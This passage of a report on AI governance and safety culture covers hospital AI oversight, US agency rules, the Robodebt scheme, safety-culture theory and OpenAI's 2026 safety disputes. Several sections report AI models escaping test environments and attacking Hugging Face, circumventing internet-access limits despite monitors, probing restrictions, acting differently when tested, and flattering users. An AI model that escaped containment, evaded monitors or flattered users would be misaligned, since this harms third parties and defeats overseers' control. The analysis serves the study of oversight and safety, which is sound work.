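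- radiologists, radiographers and clinical scientists;
- doctors from emergency and acute medicine, who act on the scans;
- academic experts in AI and image analysis;
- hospital managers, IT staff and governance staff.

The board meets monthly and works with a separate body that represents patients. It divides its work into data governance, technical performance, finance, and questions of ethics, law and privacy. Including the emergency doctors is sensible because a radiologist may be satisfied with a tool whose false alarms mostly disrupt another department.

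A US hospital committee described by the American Hospital Association (2026) has a fuller procedure for the period after approval. Before a tool goes live, staff must complete training, confirm data security and define how they will measure performance. The committee re-evaluates each tool every year and after major upgrades. Administrative tools not used in decisions about patients go through a faster review, which leaves more time for riskier tools.

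The tool's "business owner", usually the person whose department wanted it, reports the results to this committee. This person knows the work best but has a reason to present the tool as a success. Joyce and colleagues recommend that a separate governance team oversee the team that introduces a tool, with no shared members if possible. A large academic hospital has enough staff for two teams, but a rural hospital may have only one person who could serve on either.

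Committees also meet too rarely to handle a sudden fault. TechTarget describes a health system whose main AI committee meets quarterly, though it can call extra meetings and its sub-committees meet as often as weekly. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts within about a month of its first COVID-19 patient. If a committee meets quarterly, somebody needs permission to suspend a tool before the next meeting and explain the decision to the committee afterwards.

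Monitoring after launch seems to be the weakest part of oversight. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, based on interviews with 16 radiologists, found that few had robust monitoring. Most relied on manual methods, such as reviewing old cases from time to time, and complained of a lack of resources. Similarly, *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), a trade report from Digital Health Insights, says that nearly every health system has a committee to approve new tools, but few can say clearly who checks them 18 months later. This is understandable, because drift has no set date or sponsor, as a launch does.

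### The Joint Commission's guidance

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

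It asks hospitals to put someone with technical expertise in charge of AI and to keep their boards informed. Before buying a tool, hospitals should ask the vendor how it was tested and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles their patients. After buying tools, they should check those that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork.

To accommodate small hospitals, the guidance doesn't require a separate AI governance team and allows a vendor to do the monitoring under contract. That is realistic, but it means a hospital could rely on the company that sold the model to report whether it works. Given the sepsis case, a hospital should at least set its own definition of success.

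The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum for accuracy, staffing or the frequency of checks. The two organisations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. Certification might persuade hospital executives to pay for monitoring, although the hospitals that apply will probably be those that already monitor their systems.

### Chief AI officers in US agencies

US federal agencies have a more formal structure. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires each agency to have a chief AI officer. The officer promotes the use of AI, advises the agency's leaders, keeps a list of the agency's AI uses and oversees how the agency manages the risks of those uses.

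The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must justify the waiver in writing and report it to the Office of Management and Budget.

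On paper, the officer's duties cover everything a deployer needs to do, but it is difficult for the same person to spread AI through the agency and decide when to hold it back. Many officers also have another job, such as chief information officer or chief data officer.

Auditors have found that agencies often don't know whether they have enough AI staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that the Defense Department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, so it could not work out which skills it lacked. In July 2025 the GAO reported that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 571 to 1,110 in a year. Officials told the GAO that they had trouble getting enough technical resources and money for generative AI.

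The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest public hospital system, warned in January 2026 that the department's health service had approved generative AI chat tools for clinical use but had no formal way to identify, track or resolve their risks. The department had both a chief AI officer and a patient safety centre, but the officials responsible for the tools had not coordinated with the centre.

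### Robodebt

The agency running Australia's Robodebt scheme continued it despite many warnings. The scheme relied on a simple calculation called *income averaging*, which divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her income over the whole year gives A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 each time she claimed. Unless she can produce old payslips to prove otherwise, she receives a debt notice.

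Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, compliance officers chose which cases to investigate and could ask employers for missing details. Under the scheme, welfare recipients had to provide those details themselves. The department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

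The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced the warnings:

- In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that using averages to establish debts was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in 2015 did not mention this, and indicated that no change in the law was needed.
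- In early 2017, a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, about errors in the way it raised debts.
- From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. Rulings at that level were unpublished and set no precedent, so it could go on treating other people in the same way.
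- In 2018, a law firm hired by the Department of Social Services concluded in draft advice that the practice was unlawful. The department never had the advice finalised.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that the practice had no legal basis. Shortly afterwards, the government conceded a court case. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

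Staff and lawyers knew enough to recognise the problem, but none of them could stop the scheme. Their warnings went to departments that had promised the government more than a billion dollars in savings. Officials could deal with each warning separately by leaving it out of a document, declining to appeal or not asking for a final version.

### What carries over from Robodebt to AI

Robodebt used no machine learning, so it is weak evidence about how AI systems fail. Its rule could be stated in one sentence. A lawyer could judge it without seeing any code, and a claimant could disprove a debt with a payslip. The rule was wrong from the start and did not change over time.

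A model that learns from data has no such rule for staff to read. Its faults appear as error rates across many cases, which no single claimant or caseworker can see. A worker who suspects a fault can often say only that several recent cases looked odd, and that is much easier to dismiss than advice from a department's own lawyers. An agency that uses AI therefore needs routine testing even more than Robodebt's managers did.

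The organisational lessons of the case apply better to AI systems. An AI system can also multiply the number of decisions, remove the staff who used to check them and leave the people affected to prove it wrong. A manager who has promised savings has the same reason to ignore a bad test result as an unfavourable legal opinion. Before expanding the scheme, officials could have compared a few hundred averaged debts with actual payslips, an inexpensive check that would also work for an AI system.

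The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them. Publishing the rule might have been enough for a scheme like Robodebt, but experts reviewing a machine-learning system would also need test results and access to past cases.

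Testing could show that a model estimates people's incomes far more accurately than averaging did, but the agency might still have no legal right to demand money based on an estimate. Data scientists can't settle that question, so the agency's lawyers need a say before launch and a way to make sure that ministers see their advice.

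## Safety culture and what it can explain

In the Robodebt case, lawyers and compliance officers recognised the problem years before the government stopped the scheme. Investigators of industrial disasters often find a similar history of ignored warnings, and they tend to attribute it to a poor *safety culture*. This term means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals. A former member of OpenAI's safety team made the same diagnosis of the company in October 2026. But in hindsight, almost any accident looks like the product of a bad culture.

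### What the term means

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG accepted that nobody can observe attitudes directly and suggested looking at what they lead people to do.

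INSAG's first report on Chernobyl mostly blamed the operators, who had broken rules and disabled safety systems during a test. A revised report in 1992 gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Specialists had seen this happen at another plant in 1983, but nobody had properly warned the operators. INSAG also widened its account of whose safety culture had failed, from the control room to include the organisations that designed and regulated the reactors.

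Safety culture differs from written policy. A company can adopt an excellent policy and still promote the managers who ignore it, as in the cases of decoupling that Ali and colleagues describe.

Safety culture also differs from *safety climate*, which is how much priority workers currently think safety gets. Climate is easier to measure. The psychologist Dov Zohar measured it in 1980 with a questionnaire for workers at 20 Israeli factories. A popular new manager could raise climate scores within weeks, but the habits that matter under pressure might take years to change.

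Individual concern about AI risk is different from safety culture. An AI company may employ hundreds of people who worry about catastrophe and still have a poor safety culture if their worry never delays a launch.

### What a good safety culture needs

The psychologist James Reason gave the most widely used account of safety culture in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The aim is an *informed culture*, in which the people who run a system know what could currently make it fail. That requires a *reporting culture*, in which staff tell managers about errors and near misses. Staff will do so only in a *just culture*, in which reckless acts are punished, honest mistakes are not, and everyone knows where the line is. Reason adds a *flexible culture*, in which decisions pass to the people with the most relevant knowledge when things get busy or dangerous, and a *learning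 culture*, in which the organisation draws the right conclusions and makes the changes needed.

Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm describe a case from an American aircraft carrier. A seaman lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, and reported his own mistake. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the seaman received a commendation at a ceremony on deck. The ceremony showed the crew, more clearly than a written policy could have, that their officers valued people who reported their own mistakes.

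Researchers at Berkeley had begun studying carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply in the 1980s, because these seemed to have far fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest. They called them *high-reliability organisations*. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised their habits as five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

- *preoccupation with failure*: treating a small error as a possible symptom of something larger;
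- *reluctance to simplify*: distrusting the first convenient explanation;
- *sensitivity to operations*: keeping track of what front-line staff are actually dealing with;
- *commitment to resilience*: preparing to contain and recover from failures that prevention has missed;
- *deference to expertise*: letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

OpenAI's account of the flattering ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025 shows what happens without the last of these. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because its automated tests and the reactions of trial users looked good.

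The principles are sensible, but the evidence that they prevent accidents is weaker than their popularity suggests. The researchers mostly chose organisations that were already reliable, without comparing them with similar organisations that had failed, which might have had many of the same habits.

### How people get used to danger

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation of careful people can drift towards disaster. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

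Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. From 1981, engineers sometimes found that hot gas had eroded them, which the design did not allow for. Each time, they investigated, calculated that a safety margin remained, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Each safe flight seemed to prove them right. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept something they would once have treated as a warning. Flying with damaged seals had become routine by the cold morning when a joint failed completely.

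Nobody in Vaughan's account had to break a rule or act in bad faith, which makes the process hard to notice from inside. Similarly, if an AI developer's test models probe their restrictions fifty times without doing any harm, staff may start to regard probing as ordinary. Stopping rules written in advance offer some protection, provided nobody loosens them a little after each false alarm.

### Can a good organisation prevent accidents?

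The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no culture can prevent accidents forever in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand. It is *tightly coupled* if one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. In Perrow's account, small failures in such a system will sooner or later combine into an accident, however good the staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

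He also thought these systems make contradictory demands on managers, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires fixed drills and central command. The Berkeley researchers could answer that carrier crews switch between the two, following the hierarchy in quiet periods and the most knowledgeable person in busy ones.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the US military's record with nuclear weapons. The lack of any accidental nuclear explosion seems to favour the optimists, but Sagan found a series of alarming near misses, including some that safety measures had helped cause. In the 1960s, the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack or a breakdown.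 In January 1968, a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Had it hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact for the start of a Soviet strike.

Sagan later set out three general problems with *redundancy*, the use of several safeguards in case one fails. First, extra safeguards make a system more complex and may share a weakness. Second, people check less carefully when they expect someone else to check too. Third, an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks.

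A shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of using several safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are independent, all three miss the same action once in 1,000 times. But if a common fault, such as a wrong network setting, disables all three in 2% of cases, the overall failure rate is about 2.1%. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower it only to about 2.0%.

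Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code suggests that human and automated oversight of AI tend to miss the same dangerous commands. The human testers refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands that the automated classifier had let through (about 5%) than of the rest.

Each theory applies only under certain conditions, and frontier AI developers seem to fit Perrow's better:

| Condition | Theory that depends on it | Frontier AI developers |
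|---|---|---|
| Leaders put safety ahead of output | High reliability | Doubtful, since the companies compete to release models |
| Staff understand a fairly stable technology | High reliability | No, as each new model can behave in unfamiliar ways |
| Staff practise constantly for emergencies | High reliability | Little public evidence |
| Parts interact in ways nobody planned | Normal accidents | Yes, especially when many AI agents work together |
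| Failures spread faster than people can react | Normal accidents | Partly, because agents act in seconds but a company can pause a run |

Developers have the most room to improve on coupling, the last row. Coupling is partly a choice, and a company can loosen it by cutting off internet access, limiting what an agent may do before someone checks, or having a monitor halt the run automatically. These measures change the system itself, so they would help even if Perrow is right that culture has limits.

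### Why safety culture is hard to build in AI

David Manheim, who studies AI risk and policy, argues in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) that most other safety measures depend on culture. Audits and standards help a company do better if its people care about safety, but people who don't care turn them into box-ticking, much as some car makers cheated on emissions tests.

He expects AI companies to find this difficult. Airlines and nuclear operators broadly agree on what a disaster would be, but AI researchers disagree about which risks are real. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, whereas the harm from an AI system may fall on strangers years later. Other industries also keep safety in mind through checklists and drills for familiar hazards, but many of the worst AI risks have never happened. AI companies have inherited their habits from universities, where few people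 expect their research to hurt anyone, and from start-ups, which value speed.

Manheim proposes using red-teaming, audits and deliberate searches for future risks to replace some of the missing routine. An audit can publicly expose a company's carelessness even if it doesn't make the company more careful.

His argument leaves unclear how a company would start, since it needs people who care before the tools work, and hiring them depends on managers who already care. Outside pressure can provide the start, as regulation sometimes does for responsible AI teams. Experience may also help, because developers now have real containment failures to learn from, which they lacked in 2023. But most of those failures have done limited damage, and a mild accident can reassure people as easily as it alarms them.

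### David Robinson's argument against trial and error

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He announced his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, reports that Robinson later called OpenAI's culture "broken".

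Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson as saying that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He objects instead to how they work together. He says that as the company "sprints from one launch to the next", it doesn't reach the level of care he thinks is necessary. He also doubts that better rules or new laws would be enough, and his view carries some weight because he wrote the rules.

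He starts with OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, finding its problems and fixing them. He says the company "has thrived by trial and error", but that this method guarantees a failure from time to time. That only slightly exaggerates the risk. If each launch had a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 46% over 12 launches and 87% over 40.

Robinson also argues that failures get worse as models become more capable. In 2025, OpenAI's best-known mistake was a chatbot that flattered people. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that in July 2026 the company's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the harm from a typical failure grows tenfold, a company has to make failures ten times rarer just to keep the expected harm the same. Two incidents don't establish a trend, and better models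 can also make better monitors, but a more capable model can do more damage when those monitors fail.

Robinson's argument depends mainly on his claim that a future failure might be impossible to undo. He cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written that there was a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Companies can't use trial and error if a failure leaves nobody able to try again, so Robinson concludes that they have to get things nearly right the first time.

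Someone who thinks such a loss of control is very unlikely could accept everything else in the essay and keep using trial and error. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely that loss is, and observing a company's culture will not settle it.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). A single human mistake should then not be enough to cause a disaster. He says he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. If that is typical of the company, hiring people with that experience would be one of the cheapest improvements available.

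The essay gives an example of why layers of safeguards matter. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but a model in training still got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system, which was the second layer, alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have done.

Sagan's objections apply here, and AI adds another. A model may search for a gap in every safety layer in order to finish a task. Engineers do not face this problem with the pumps in a nuclear plant, and they can estimate how often each pump will break. Robinson seems to recognise the problem with AI, because he also calls for a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models. He points out that the field has no complete definition of alignment, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

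The industries Robinson chose also learned much from failure. American nuclear operators set up a joint body to share lessons after the accident at Three Mile Island, and aviation became safe partly through decades of crash investigations. They could learn this way because even a terrible accident left the industry able to correct itself. Robinson's analogy therefore describes how these industries work now better than it explains how they became safe.

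Many online commenters responded by asking how much OpenAI stock he owned, and some suggested that frightening essays help advertise the company. His finances might affect his motives, but not whether failures become more dangerous as models improve. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as a relatively reliable witness because he came from outside Silicon Valley and joined in 2023 sceptical of both AI enthusiasm and predictions of doom. He was not a programmer, so his account is better evidence about how the company makes decisions than about the technical quality of its safeguards.

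### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*, which means releasing increasingly capable systems in stages and using what it learns from each to make the next safer. It explained its reasons in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) and *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025).

Part of the argument is that no laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a model. For example, a test with a few hundred people might have included none of the conversations about suicide and delusion that OpenAI's clinicians now study, though many occur every day in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

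OpenAI also argues that gradual release gives governments, schools and other institutions time to adapt. Models' abilities keep growing even when companies withhold them, so a company that kept everything private for five years might then confront the public with a sudden and much larger change. The company could also be less safe because it would have learned nothing from outsiders. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages because it feared misuse, and it later said this was more caution than the model's power warranted.

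This argument is strong when failures are small, visible and reversible. The flattering update met all three conditions reasonably well, because users noticed the problem quickly and OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days. The argument weakens when any condition fails. For example, a model that helps someone design a weapon may do harm before anybody notices.

The Hugging Face attack doesn't fully support either side's argument, because the models involved were in a test. Keeping them from the public would not have prevented the attack, so it doesn't count against gradual release itself. But OpenAI also can't defend the attack as a harm worth accepting in order to learn from users. The attack raises the question of whether the company had carried its habit of fixing problems afterwards into its own laboratories, where that habit was much harder to excuse.

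OpenAI has since behaved more cautiously. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that the company shelved a model that failed safety tests, paused training of its most advanced models, and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. A spokesperson said in response to Robinson's essay that OpenAI was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. If it does this, it will no longer rely on trial and error for the most dangerous abilities, which is most of what Robinson asked for.

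### Was culture the cause?

The best evidence for a cultural explanation comes from months before the attack, when two employees e-mailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

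In Reason's terms, the company had some reporting and little learning. Vaughan's normalisation of deviance seems to fit the episode less well. The engineers she studied had come to believe that damaged seals were safe, while these two employees saw the danger and the executives responded with a deadline. That is closer to an ordinary trade-off between speed and safety, and the remedy is different. People who no longer see a risk need a reviewer who is new to the work, but if they see it and proceed anyway, someone needs the power to stop them.

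Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, had made the same complaint two years before the attack. When he resigned in May 2024, he said that safety culture had lost out to "shiny products", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). His criticism was not hindsight, but it was too general to count as a successful prediction, whereas the two employees had identified monitoring during tests.

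Culture looks like a less complete explanation when companies are compared. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, yet its models also broke into real systems during tests, after a configuration error. When two companies with different reputations have similar accidents in the same few months, the accidents probably have a common cause, such as competition, immature security or the kind of technology Perrow described. Culture could still explain how quickly each company noticed and how honestly it responded.

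### Measuring culture before an accident

If a bad safety culture can be identified only after an accident, calling it the cause adds nothing to the fact that the accident happened. People who explain accidents by culture therefore need ways to measure it beforehand.

Safety culture is usually measured by surveying staff, and the results have some relation to safety. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared survey results from 63 American nuclear sites with official performance measures. Sites with better scores tended to perform better, though the relation was clearer in the same year than in the following one. Beus and colleagues (2010) pooled studies of many workplaces and found that past injuries predicted a company's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. The surveys evidently measure, in part, how people feel after something has gone wrong.

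A survey can still give a warning. BP hired consultants to study its Texas City refinery in late 2004, and they reported in January 2005 that many workers feared a catastrophic accident. An explosion there killed 15 people that March. But to judge how useful such surveys are, one would also need to know how many refineries with equally frightened workers had no explosion.

An independent panel found in 2007 that BP had also mistaken falling rates of personal injury, from things like slips and falls, for evidence that its refineries were safe from explosions. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it took a drop in harmful chatbot answers as evidence that its test environments were secure.

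Counting reports of problems has a different drawback, since a higher count may only mean that staff are more willing to report. Amy Edmondson (1996) studied hospital nursing teams and found that better-led teams had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because nurses felt able to admit them. A safety team that wanted to measure its company's culture would do better to record how long each report waits for a reply, who decides what to do about it, and how often a safety objection delays a launch.

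The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies from outside. In its summer edition, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

The index mainly covers published safety frameworks, test results, policies and track records, supplemented by survey answers from five companies. Only one indicator directly concerns reporting culture. The experts can see whether a company has a whistleblowing policy and whether public disputes have followed, but not how a manager reacts to a bad test result. Small differences between grades also mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have been a C+. If all seven experts graded it in every domain, one expert marking it one step higher throughout would have prevented the fall.

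The index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, about six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which makes it a rough test of whether outsiders can spot trouble in advance. The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but they also recommended that it evaluate the risks of internal use before giving models to staff widely, and remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. They had noticed weaknesses in how the company supervised models before release, but nobody could have predicted an accident from the grade.

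Accidents are weak evidence about culture because they are rare. Suppose a poor culture doubles the chance of a serious failure at each launch, from 1% to 2%. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one failure would be 11% at a company with a good culture and 22% at a company with a poor one. Seeing an accident should therefore only about double the odds that the culture is poor, and a clean record is even weaker evidence that it is good. NASA flew 87 successful shuttle missions between the loss of Challenger and the loss of Columbia in 2003. The board that investigated the Columbia disaster found that many of the organisational failings behind the Challenger disaster had persisted.

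Researchers could learn more by having a developer's staff predict particular failures. Every six months, they might ask staff anonymously which safeguard is most likely to fail next, seal the answers, and later compare them with what happened. If staff regularly named the right safeguard and managers regularly left it unrepaired, researchers would have evidence of a bad culture besides the accident it was supposed to explain.

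## Independence of safety staff and freedom to raise concerns

The two OpenAI employees who warned that the company was monitoring its tests poorly had spotted a real weakness, but they had to take it to executives who wanted those tests finished. Warnings like theirs depend on good judgement, but also on how independent safety staff are of the people who want to launch a product and what they expect to happen to them if they object.

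### Four kinds of independence

A safety team can be independent in at least four ways, and in some of them without the others. Companies often call a team independent because it has its own manager.

- *Reporting line*: safety staff answer to someone who isn't also responsible for launching the product.
- *Budget*: the team controls enough money, staff and computing power to do its work. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling highly capable AI. When Jan Leike, who co-led that work, resigned the next year, he said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".
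- *Information*: the team can see what it needs without permission from the people it checks, and can report what it finds. Fortune (2024) describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.
- *Employment*: a manager who dislikes a finding can't easily fire, demote or sideline the person who made it.

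Job security is the hardest of these for a company to grant, because every employer wants to be able to dismiss people for misconduct. But the others are less effective without it, since a team with its own budget and full access to the models may still soften its reports if its members fear for their jobs.

### Separate or embedded teams

A company can put its safety staff in a separate team or embed them in its product teams. The main argument for a separate team is that its manager can back an objection without missing her own launch target. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. It recommended a technical authority funded by headquarters and not responsible for schedule or cost.

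Boeing's experience shows the risk of embedding safety staff in business units. The US aviation regulator lets some Boeing employees certify parts of the company's own aircraft on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, which congressional investigators later made public, 39% of the employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of its business units.

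The argument for embedding safety staff in product teams is that people who work on a product every day know where its problems are. A separate reviewer often arrives late and reads documents the product team chose to give her. She is also easier to ignore, as the lawyers who warned about Robodebt were. An embedded engineer may be able to fix a fault the day she finds it, without writing a report or having to persuade anyone.

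Suppose an embedded safety team notices 80% of serious problems and gets 30% of those fixed before launch, while a separate team notices 40% and gets 60% of those fixed. Each team gets 24% of serious problems fixed before launch. If the separate team had the embedded team's access to information, it would also notice 80% and get 48% fixed. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how structure may matter less than whether safety staff have both knowledge and influence.

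Even a separate safety team has to meet a deadline set by whoever chooses the release date. In 2024, OpenAI compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Members of the safety team said they felt pressure to meet a launch date that leadership had set, and the company had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, as Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* reports.

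A mixed arrangement seems best for most developers. Safety staff would work beside the people who train the models, but a safety executive would hire them, review their work and set their pay. A small separate group would judge the overall risk. Safety staff would have two bosses who may disagree, which is frustrating but makes the conflict between speed and safety visible.

### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

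In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving as part of a reorganisation. An executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

There is a reasonable case for putting one executive in charge of both research and safety. Much safety work is research, and an executive who runs both can slow a training run without first having to persuade an equal. But that executive also has to weigh research progress against safety on her own. If the jobs are separate, either executive can take a disagreement to the chief executive or the board, whereas if one person holds both, the board may see only her decision and never learn that there was a serious argument against it.

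A separate dispute concerns OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

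OpenAI replied on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks. A biologist is better placed than a generalist to judge a biological risk. The two sides disagree about whether a team still exists above these leads, which matters because some dangers involve more than one subject. A model might be only moderately good at hacking and at improving other AI systems, yet be dangerous because it can do both. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could combine these findings, but only if somebody has the time and the duty to do so. A list of who attends the meeting where that happens would be more informative than the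 team's name.

How Jain's position affects her staff's independence depends on whom she reports to. If her boss is also responsible for research progress, the staff's reporting line is separate from research only as far up as Jain.

### The warnings about monitoring

The two employees who e-mailed executives about monitoring feared that the company could not judge how capable its newest models were or keep them secure. They told The New York Times, which published its account on 29 September 2026, that executives replied but added no security measures.

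凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, reports that the e-mails were not an isolated case. The two employees said staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and the company had either ignored them or acted too slowly. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes all safety reports seriously and has internal channels for them. He acknowledged that it needed to move faster, and said it had slowed some AI development while it improved the security of its research and testing.

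Outsiders met a similar reaction. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. In messages that the Times saw, OpenAI's chief information security officer belittled their effort to demonstrate it. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five people familiar with the matter, reports that complaints about security began before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Employees took them to top leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. A spokesperson said OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One of the sources said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers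 to work on security infrastructure.

These accounts come mostly from people whose warnings later looked right. A large company receives many warnings, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many turned out to be wrong or how many it quietly acted on. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

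The e-mails reached the right people and got an answer, so the employees already had a way to raise concerns. But they also needed someone to appeal to who had the power to delay the tests and no stake in finishing them on time.

### When employees speak up

Amy Edmondson defined *psychological safety* in 1999 as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. Members of such a team can admit a mistake, ask a basic question or contradict the boss without expecting to be humiliated or punished. Her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors.

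Psychological safety differs from job security, because a person who can't be fired may still fear looking foolish. It also varies within a company, so a researcher may argue freely with her own team but say nothing in front of a vice president.

Employees commonly stay silent about concerns at work. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in several industries, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers.

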